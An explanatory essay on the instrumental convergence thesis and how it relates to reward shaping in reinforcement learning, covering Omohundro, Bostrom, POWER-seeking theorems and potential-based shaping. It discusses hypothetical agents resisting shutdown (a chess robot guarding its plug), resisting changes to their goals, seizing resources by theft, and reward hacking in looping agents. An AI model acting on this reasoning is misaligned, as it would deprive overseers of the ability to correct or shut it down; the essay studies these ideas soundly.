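# Instrumental subgoals of planners and shaping terms in reward design

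## The question and the terms it needs

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental subgoal* is something it pursues only because it expects doing so to help it reach a final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that capable agents with very different final goals will adopt many of the same instrumental subgoals, including staying in existence, gaining resources and learning more. Omohundro (2008) argued for a version of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012) gave it its present name in *The Superintelligent Will*.

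Reward design is an engineering practice in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an algorithm adjusts a system's behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical score, the *reward*. This works well when the system receives reward often. When reward is rare, designers may add terms to the score for such things as encountering something new, keeping control over the surroundings or not falling over. Any quantity that a designer adds in this way to guide learning is a *shaping term*. An *intrinsic reward* is a shaping term that depends on the system's own experience or abilities and not on the task.

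Planners' instrumental subgoals and the shaping terms used in reward design look similar. For example, a curiosity bonus rewards a system for encountering what it cannot yet predict, or for getting better at predicting it, which resembles the subgoal of acquiring knowledge. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares seven such methods. All of them contain a predictive model, but they differ in what the model predicts and how its predictions are turned into a reward.

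The counterpart of power-seeking is *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. A designer who uses it as a reward encourages the system to be where its actions make the most difference. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) traces the measure to a search for a simple quantity that an organism could maximise to help it survive, and suggests that it can explain an animal's will to dominate its pack. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) explains that the agent strengthens the link between its actions and their outcomes regardless of the reward those outcomes carry.

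Self-preservation has the clearest counterpart among shaping terms. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, the reward at each step has three parts: 1 point if the robot is "healthy" (roughly, if it has not fallen over), a reward for forward speed, and a small deduction for forceful movements. At the default settings, moving at one metre per second adds as much reward as staying upright. A robot that balanced on the spot for the full 1,000 steps would collect close to 1,000 points. The older documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, calls the point for staying upright an "alive bonus", and the robot-learning library mjlab includes a similar term as a "survival bonus".

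*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) takes the resemblance further than most, assigning each of six instrumental goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. Resource acquisition and freedom from interference fall under empowerment, and self-preservation falls under both. Kapelko found no instrumental goal outside the scheme, but this is weak support for the resemblance. Kapelko concedes that the definition of agency behind the scheme has weak formal grounds, and the assignments are judgements without derivations. Three of the six goals are assigned to "curiosity or empowerment only", a category so loose that few goals could have failed to fit.

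Still, one could argue that the success of these bonuses supports the convergence thesis. Designers have found that the same few bonuses help systems learn in many different environments, as we would expect if knowledge, control and survival are useful for almost any goal.

A critic will answer that the lists name different kinds of things, because a shaping term is part of what the training algorithm maximises and adds reward even when this achieves nothing further, while an instrumental subgoal has value only for what it helps achieve. On this view, adding a curiosity bonus changes what the system is trained to do, so we learn little from the result about which subgoals an agent would work out without the bonus.

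### Reward, value and the two sorts of agent

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a *state*. In each state, the agent can take certain *actions*. When it takes one, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of taking each one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function determines what problem the agent is trying to solve. A designer who changes the rewards may therefore change the problem, even if the environment and the available actions otherwise stay the same.

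The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and not merely at the next step. Most formulations also apply *discounting*, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The designer picks a discount factor, written γ, usually a little below 1, and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay:

total = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at the next step, 9 at the step after that, and 8.1 one step later.

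The *value* of a state is this discounted total, as expected from that state onward. It depends on how the agent will behave from there, and for an agent that chooses well the relevant figure is the value under the best available policy. When each action has a certain outcome, a short rule gives it:

V(s) = the largest, over the available actions, of [ reward for the action + γ × V(next state) ]

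The designer sets the reward at each step, and value follows from those rewards and the layout of the environment. An agent that compares its options compares them by value, so it will pass up a reward now for a state that leads to more reward later.

Designers often build the reward by adding shaping terms to a *task reward*, which expresses what they want done. In *Hopper*, the reward for moving forward is roughly the task reward, and the point for staying upright is a shaping term. The training algorithm receives only the sum, which doesn't show how much each term contributed.

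The word "intrinsic" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning, it describes how a reward is produced. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. Philosophers often use the same word for what is worth having for its own sake. A reward can be intrinsic in the first sense but not the second, as when a designer adds it purely to improve performance on a task. The term "final goal" avoids this ambiguity.

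The two literatures deal with two kinds of agent. A *planner* chooses actions by using a model of its environment to work out their consequences. A *learner* is a system whose behaviour a training algorithm adjusts in response to reward, making behaviour that earned more reward more likely. A learner need not represent its environment or its goal. The same system can be both, since training may produce a planner. The convergence thesis is about what planners will work out for themselves, whereas designers write shaping terms for learners, which have to find good behaviour by trial and error.

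### A key and a chest

A small example shows the difference between reward and value. An agent begins in a start room and goes to a key room, where it picks up a key. It can then stay in the key room or go on and open a chest. Opening the chest gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

We can find the values by working backwards. Opening the chest from the key room earns 10 at the next step, and nothing follows. Staying for one step and then opening it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Opening at once is better, so the key room has a value of 10. Moving from the start room to the key room earns 0 and leads to a state worth 10, so the start room has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

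| State | Reward for arriving | Value from there on |
|---|---|---|
| Start room | 0 | 9 |
| Key room | 0 | 10 |
| Chest open, episode over | 10 | 0 |

In the last two rows, opening the chest gives all the reward and leaves none to come, while entering the key room gives no reward but has the highest value on the map. A planner in the start room wants the key, in the sense that it would give something up to get it. If the door to the key room charged a fee, and the alternative were to end with nothing, the planner would pay any fee below 9. The key has no reward of its own, so the planner wants it only because of the chest.

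That interest also depends on the planner's beliefs. Suppose the planner learns that the key does not fit. Opening the chest would still give a reward of 10, so the final goal has not changed, but the value of the key room drops from 10 to 0 and the planner no longer has any reason to go there. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an everyday example. A man who wants chocolate puts his car keys in his pocket to drive to the supermarket, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and takes the keys out again.

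The essay also makes the stronger claim that instrumental value is "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans". The example supports this. A planner could list whole plans and score each one: go and open the chest (9); go, wait a step and then open it (8.1); go and stay for ever (0). It would choose the first without calculating a value for the key room. Values of intermediate states save the planner from listing every plan, which becomes impossible when plans are long. They serve no other purpose, and a good planner drops them when they stop being accurate.

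Rewards also differ from values in that they can be added up, since the agent's score is defined as a sum of discounted rewards. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that instrumental value depends on an event's expected future, so adding it up across events risks counting the same good more than once. Here the start room's value of 9 and the key room's value of 10 add up to 19, although there is only one chest and it pays 10.

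### Three questions

*Are an instrumental subgoal and a shaping term the same kind of thing?* At first sight, the table makes them seem different. The planner's interest in the key shows up in the value column, whereas a designer who rewarded the agent for entering the key room would be adding a number to the reward column. Whether that number changes the best policy or only speeds up learning depends on the form of the bonus, and can be calculated. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that AI research examines how instrumental goals emerge, grow and can be reduced, but largely leaves open the philosophical question of what sort of thing they are.

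Psychologists faced a similar problem decades earlier. In a 1950 paper, Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. One influential theory, Clark Hull's, held that such behaviour must get its motivating force from needs like hunger, through learned association. In the terms above, this would make curiosity a matter of value. Singh and colleagues explain that most psychologists gave up this view because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the association, and because the chance to explore stays rewarding without being paired again with food or relief, whereas a learned reward fades. Singh and colleagues therefore treat intrinsic rewards as primary, built in from the start of an agent's life, and warn against equating them with a value function. This is good evidence that animals have built-in motives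 to explore, but it doesn't show how far engineers' shaping terms work in the same way, or rule out that evolution built the motive in because exploring was useful.

The same thing can have either final or instrumental value. Bostrom remarks that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival. He adds that an artificial agent need not, but that it would still have instrumental reasons to survive under a fairly wide range of conditions. Knowing that a system protects itself therefore does not settle whether it values survival for its own sake or as a means to something else.

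*Do subgoals and bonuses pick out the same states and behaviours?* They could, even if they differ in kind. A planner's values and a designer's bonus might both favour the key room. They might also differ, as existing bonuses already do from one another. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that an agent with plenty of control over its surroundings satisfies the empowerment measure even if it knows little else about the environment, and that this would not be enough under the earlier curiosity methods. Neither rule refers to a task. A planner that gathers knowledge in order to open the chest has no use for facts that cannot affect how, or whether, it opens the chest, while an agent driven only by a curiosity bonus has no such limit. The overlap therefore has to be worked out mathematically for each bonus.

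Evidence about shaping terms bears on instrumental subgoals only with further argument. When a survival bonus helps a simulated robot learn to hop, the result concerns a learner, one training algorithm and a family of tasks that people chose. The convergence thesis concerns planners and a very wide range of goals. To connect the two, an argument has to show that the bonus helped because survival is useful for the task, and not because of some quirk of the training method. Even then, it would show only that survival is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about power. Agents might find power greatly conducive to many of their goals, but it would remain to be shown that they care so little about the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to get it.

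Evidence about planners' instrumental subgoals might also inform reward design. If control over its surroundings helps a system with almost any goal, a designer who does not yet know the system's task has a reason to reward it for control in the meantime.

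## What Omohundro and Bostrom claim about planners

Omohundro and Bostrom arrive at similar lists of subgoals from different starting points. Omohundro starts from the theory of rational choice. He calls the subgoals *drives*, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes them as instrumental subgoals that a rational system develops to maximise its expected utility.

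### From rational choice to drives

The argument applies to any system that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) says that the system's goal and design don't matter, and that it could use neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. A powerful system can change its own software and hardware, and it has a strong reason to do so because a better algorithm will improve its performance from then on. It also has a reason to make these changes carefully, since a mistake that altered its goals would lead it to act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He concludes that the system will want to study its own workings and spell out its goals.

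A system with several competing goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, needs a way to weigh them. Economists use a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. According to the expected utility theorem, which Omohundro traces to von Neumann, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or others can exploit it and it will lose resources without any gain by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles without ending up better off. Competitors and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can inspect its own design can look for the rest, so Omohundro expects it to get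 steadily closer to the rational agent of economic theory.

The drives then follow from calculating expected utility. Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. Suppose it expects 1,000 more wins if nobody interferes, there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it today, and guarding the plug would take up time worth 20 wins. Ignoring the plug gives 900 expected wins and guarding it gives 980, so the robot guards it, although its utility function doesn't reward survival. If the chance of unplugging were 1%, ignoring the plug would give 990 expected wins, so the robot would keep playing. Omohundro (2016) summarizes the core of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if a system aims to play good chess and can't play while it is off, it should try to stay on.

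Omohundro uses similar reasoning to derive drives to acquire resources, use them efficiently and improve oneself. The chess robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Its utility function doesn't penalize theft or murder. As a remedy, Omohundro proposes building systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement.

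The weakest step is the claim that systems of any design will turn into expected-utility maximisers. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if a clever bookmaker turns up and the agent agrees to bet. An agent that expects no such bookmaker, or refuses all bets, has little to lose and may save effort by leaving its inconsistencies alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical of this kind of argument, although he adopts expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption. The chess calculation doesn't depend on this step, because it works for any system that already chooses by expected utility.

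### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He notes that we wouldn't usually say people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing helps most people avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their goals. He instead expects agents to have reasons to pursue certain instrumental subgoals across a wide range of final goals and situations.

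He gives five categories of things that agents would have such reasons to pursue, and qualifies each one.

| Category | Why it helps | When the reason weakens or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | The goal does not extend into the future, or the agent can make copies of itself |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) | A future self with the same goals will work towards them | Changing a goal would win others' trust, satisfy their preferences or save storage, or the agent has preferences about its own goals |
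| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or learning costs more than it brings |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more out of the same inputs | Acquiring the technology and learning to use it cost too much |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | The agent has no cheap way to get more, or rivals already hold what there is |

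Bostrom argues that probes able to copy themselves would let an agent collect resources across the universe with roughly the effort of one launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have a reason to collect them, since it could use them to build defences and computers. Bostrom says that agents without such technology may not find it worthwhile to put effort into gaining resources.

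Omohundro makes a broader claim than Bostrom about how many agents will pursue these subgoals. He applies it to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and says that more resources help with almost all goals. His weakest requirement is in his argument that a system will clarify its goals, where the system needs only some ability to model the future effects of its actions and reason about them. Bostrom thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, and by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He therefore concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. He also warns that the thesis predicts such an agent's subgoals but not its particular actions, since it might pursue them in ways that would not occur to us.

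Neither author explains how to count goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "almost all" and "a wide range" have no definite meaning until someone says how much weight each goal gets. Later formal work specifies a weighting.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's thesis joins two claims with the word "implying". The *usefulness claim* is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The *derivation claim* is that capable planners with such goals will therefore pursue those things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad argues that the second claim is much harder to establish. The usefulness claim is about each goal separately, but an agent usually has many goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one of them. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,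 because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He says a further argument is needed to conclude that agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

The best reply is that a planner's scruples are among its goals. If a planner maximises a single utility function, that function already includes everything it cares about, and the planner will pursue whatever is useful after weighing all the drawbacks. The derivation claim then follows, provided that "useful" means useful on balance. Omohundro's chess robot is the extreme case because it has no scruples to weigh. This reply only narrows the disagreement, because Thorstad can still say that we don't know what future systems will care about, and that they might care about many of the same drawbacks we do.

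J. Dmitri Gallow's paper "Instrumental Divergence" disputes the usefulness claim itself. Thorstad reports that Gallow puts three constraints on what we may assume about an artificial agent's desires, and finds that they leave few convergent subgoals. Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping their options open. But disempowering humanity might close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent biased towards keeping options open need not maximise the chance that they stay open. Tarsney gives a partial reply: most expected-utility maximisers would be attracted to a good chance of near-total control, because it would let them bring about almost any outcome they liked, unless their alternatives were already very good or the drawbacks very large. He accepts that we may learn relatively little from convergence about agents in a world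 like ours, where even the most powerful cannot hope for such control.

Another objection concerns only Bostrom's second category, keeping one's final goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They call this the *timing problem*. The best reply is that the agent decides how to respond to a proposed change while it still has its old goal. Omohundro imagines someone trying to alter the chess robot's utility function so that it also rewards checkers. The robot still cares only about chess and expects to play less of it after the change, so it resists. This reply works for changes that a planner foresees and can prevent, but it gives us no reason to expect an agent to keep goals that drift without its ever facing a decision about them.

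Omohundro and Bostrom accept that a planner will sometimes welcome a change to its goals, even when it foresees the change. In his talk, Omohundro credits one such case to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and let its opponent see that it has this desire. The threat would then be credible, and might deter an attack on whatever the agent valued before.

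### POWER in a small graph

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the usefulness claim using Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. They began without any rewards and asked what follows from the environment's structure alone.

In their small example, an agent at a starting state can go to three places, and it can't come back. One is a dead end, where it stays forever. The left-hand room has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must return to it on the next move after visiting the other. The right-hand room also has two states, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them.

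Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there. Each goal is a reward function R, and V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for that function. Their measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many reward functions, of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

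In this example, each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. At the dead end, the agent receives the same reward at every step, so POWER is 1/2, the average reward. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in whichever of the two states has the larger reward. Two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three parts that are equal on average, so the larger reward averages 2/3, which is the room's POWER. POWER is lower in the left-hand room, about 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the agent can occupy one of its two states only on every other step.

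These figures depend on how we spread the rewards. If we knew that only the dead end had a reward, then the dead end would have the highest POWER. So Turner and colleagues compare all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards among the states. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, we can swap the reward of each left-hand state with that of its counterpart on the right. Going right is then better, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. Each arrangement that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, so arrangements favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right. The agent can also stay in the second state on the right, which it can't do on the left, and for some sets of rewards this means that most arrangements favour the right.

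The same kind of reasoning applies to shutdown, which designers often model as a dead end. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards seeks the highest long-run average reward. In the small graph, the agent could stay in the dead end or in any of three other states, so if rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the dead end is the best choice less than a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues make the same point about *Pac-Man*. A ghost that catches the player sends it to a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can reach thousands of others. Under most reward functions, the agent therefore does better by staying alive, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's score.

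The theorem supports the usefulness claim for environments with the right symmetries, but it assumes the derivation claim. Turner and colleagues represent highly intelligent agents by optimal policies, which by definition take the best action, so the agent always does what is most useful. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but don't prove, that highly intelligent agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

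Thorstad raises two further problems. The first replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, even if the agent would do nothing there but count sheep. Designers could then keep agents out of trouble by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all these sheep-counting states as much the same, we are no longer counting states, and the argument about shutdown loses its support as well.

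His second problem is that we can't predict what a particular agent will do by counting rearranged values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no prior information, and that in practice we know designers try to specify good ones. They add that designers may still find it hard to specify rewards that don't favour harmful power-seeking. Their result is best read as a starting estimate made without prior information, which we should revise using evidence about how people train a system.

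In this model, a designer's bonus is part of the goal, because the reward function is an input. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, or a distribution of them, and derive what the best policies do. As an example of uncertainty about the reward function, they mention a system in a known environment whose exact reward shaping or intrinsic motivation we don't know. The subgoals are what the agent does to obtain the reward. If a designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every step outside the dead end, the reward of the other seven states in the graph rises, and the agent has a different goal. A bonus can also give rise to subgoals of its own. Turner and colleagues note that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps an agent optimise curiosity as well as complete the game.

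POWER, by contrast, is not part of the reward function. The agent maximises value for its own reward function, while POWER is an average over reward functions it might have had. Maximising value can conflict with seeking POWER, and Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is not optimal for most reward functions. If a designer rewarded the agent for empowerment, control would become part of the goal. The formalism does not model training, so it does not show whether a system trained on a reward function adopts that function as its goal.

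### Decision trees without rewards

Tarsney aims for a more general result. He objects that the existing theorems assume the agent's final goal is a discounted sum of rewards, and that they make substantial assumptions about its environment. In his version, the agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. The agent has a utility for each outcome and receives no rewards along the way. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each possible outcome.

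Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by a "random agent", whose utilities come from a probability distribution with three properties. The distribution has no bias towards any outcome, doesn't rule out any utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Roughly, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes this precise in four ways and, for each, proves a result about how a random agent will choose between two positions, A and B.

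| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| A allows every lottery that B allows, and some others | More likely A than B |
| A extends what B allows in every direction | A, with probability 1 |
| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely A as B |
| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More likely A than B |

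Two of the familiar subgoals, survival and gathering free information, fit this scheme well. Destroying an agent leaves only one lottery, because the agent can have no further effect. A surviving agent could probably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. Free information doesn't remove any options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney regards the case for acquiring resources as more tenuous, since the claim that money or energy helps with every end requires a good deal of idealisation.

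Gallow objects that claims of this kind risk being empty, because if power just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without drawbacks, it is obviously worth having. Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative. When one position extends another in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk to reach the first. His definitions also don't depend on what a particular agent wants, so they allow predictions about agents whose goals we don't know.

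Definitions of power don't always allow us to compare two options, and Tarsney proves that no definition could. Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. It can either rule out one outcome and face even odds on the other two, or raise one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third prefers to rule out the third, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. If it assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the others, it prefers to raise that outcome's probability, for an expected utility of 3/5 instead of 1/2. Which choice is more likely depends on whether agents tend to like many outcomes or few, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals. The instrumental convergence thesis therefore predicts behaviour in some situations but not in others.

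Tarsney's model drops rewards and attaches utilities only to final outcomes, so an agent that valued novelty for its own sake would have to value outcomes partly by how much novelty they contained. A novelty bonus would therefore still be part of what the agent wants, as it is in Turner and colleagues' model. Tarsney also assumes the derivation claim, since his agents maximise expected utility by definition, and he does not claim that real systems will have anything like random goals.

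### Four properties of a subgoal

These accounts describe planners differently, but in all of them a subgoal matters because it serves another goal. Subgoals therefore have four properties, and Bostrom's qualifications illustrate each one.

A planner's subgoals depend on its beliefs. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it gets new information, but has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. The planner whose key did not fit the chest is a simple example of a change in subgoals.

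A planner also drops a subgoal that is no longer useful. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that wanted intelligence only as a means would have no reason to keep it once it had no more decisions to make.

An agent can drop an instrumental subgoal when it has a better means to its final goal. For example, an agent with access to reliable experts may have little need for knowledge of its own, and software that can copy itself or move to another machine need not care about preserving any particular copy. It still has a reason to protect the pursuit of its goal, which is why Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, in a sense, more fundamental than survival.

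Finally, the plan determines how much of a subgoal is worth pursuing. A planner weighs the benefits of better technology against the resources and effort needed to obtain it and learn to use it, and stops when further improvement isn't worth them. Even a planner with a limited goal may keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would keep acquiring resources if it had nothing better to do and could get them without giving anything up.

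## What an added reward term does to the goal being learned

A planner gives up on the key once it learns that the key is useless. A system trained with a reward for having the key has no reason to give it up, because the key still earns that reward. When designers shape a reward, they train the system on a sum:

training reward = task reward + w × added term

The weight w sets how much the added term counts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys methods that revise the added term during training. In the usual arrangement it describes, designers train the system on the sum of the task reward and the weighted term but evaluate it on the task reward alone. Shaping is therefore safe only if the best policy for the sum is also the best policy for the task.

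### A bonus for being in the key room

In the key-and-chest example, the chest gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of b for every step that ends in the key room, so the agent receives it on arriving and again each time it stays.

From the key room, the agent can open the chest and earn 10. If it stays for ever, it earns

b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = b / (1 − 0.9) = 10b

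The agent could also stay for a few steps and then open the chest, but this is worth a weighted average of 10b and 10, so it is never better than both of the simpler plans. The best plan is to open the chest at once if b is below 1 and never to open it if b is above 1. With a bonus of 2, staying is worth 20, so an agent that maximises the training reward will stay in the key room for ever and earn no task reward. The designer added the bonus because the key leads to the chest, but the bonus has made the key a goal in itself.

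Staying is better than opening the chest when b is greater than 10 × (1 − γ), so the threshold falls as the discount factor γ rises. It is 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. If only the next step's reward counted (γ = 0), the bonus would have to exceed 10. A designer therefore can't tell whether a bonus is safe by comparing it with the reward for the task. The designer has to compare the discounted total that the agent can collect by repeating it, which grows with γ.

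A small bonus may also stop being safe when the environment changes. Suppose the key doesn't fit the chest, and a second door in the start room leads to a coin, which earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent should now take the coin. But with a bonus of 0.5, which did no harm when the key worked, going to the key room and staying there is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. The agent therefore ignores the coin, whereas a planner that maximized only the task reward would take it.

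*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes two well-known cases of this problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer, but it learned to circle the goal, earning reward on each approach without ever arriving. Amodei and Clark reported in 2016 that an agent in a boat race, rewarded for hitting targets along the course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets without completing the lap. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer, whose accumulated bonuses for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring. In all these cases, as in the key room, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly.

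### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added term that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a score, called its *potential* and written Φ. For a step from state s to state s′, the added term is

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this term leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer chooses. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lack this form, such as the bicycle's, which rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away.

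The proof works by adding up the terms along a path. Over the first two steps, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state, s₁, cancels. The same happens to every intermediate state on a longer path, so after T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The added terms therefore change every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

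If the key room has a potential of c, and the start room and the finished episode each have a potential of 0, then entering the key room earns 0.9c. Each step of staying there earns 0.9c − c = −0.1c, and opening the chest earns 10 − c. Staying forever gives a discounted total of −c, so opening the chest is better by exactly 10, however large the designer makes c. From the start room, the route to the chest is worth 0.9c + 0.9 × (10 − c) = 9, the same as before.

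Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, from a course on reinforcement learning, derives the result one action at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = average over next states of [ R + γ × largest Q(s′, a′) ]

We can subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the bracket:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average over next states of [ R + F + γ × (largest Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

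Q − Φ satisfies the equation for the shaped task. Only one function does, so Q − Φ gives the values of actions in that task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number. Bahrpeyma warns that people sometimes misread this as meaning that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The bonus of 0.5, for example, left the best policy alone when the key worked but changed it when the key didn't fit. For designers who know the environment, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

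### The planner's values as potentials

The theorem holds for any potentials, but some help learning much more than others. Suppose the designer uses the values we calculated for the planner as potentials: 9 for the start room, 10 for the key room and 0 for the finished episode. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from a plain bonus of 2.

| Move | Task reward | With a plain bonus of 2 | With the planner's values as potentials |
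|---|---|---|---|
| Start room to key room | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Stay in the key room | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Open the chest | 10 | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |

With the planner's values as potentials, moving on scores 0 and staying scores −1. If the agent could also wait in the start room, waiting would score 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. A system that always took the action with the highest immediate reward would therefore follow the planner's path to the chest.

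In general, when the potentials are the true values, the average shaped reward for an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how far the action falls short of the best one available. This quantity, the action's *advantage*, is zero for the best action and negative for all others, so the system never has to wait to find out whether it chose well. Bahrpeyma reports that Laud and DeJong explained the benefits of shaping in similar terms in 2003. In their account, shaping shortens the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Perfect potentials shorten it to a single decision.

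The ideal shaping term therefore contains the same information as the planner's valuation of its subgoals, but it works only because the designer encodes this information as a difference between states. If the designer instead rewarded the agent with the key room's value of 10 for every step that ended there, staying forever would be worth 100, and the agent would never open the chest.

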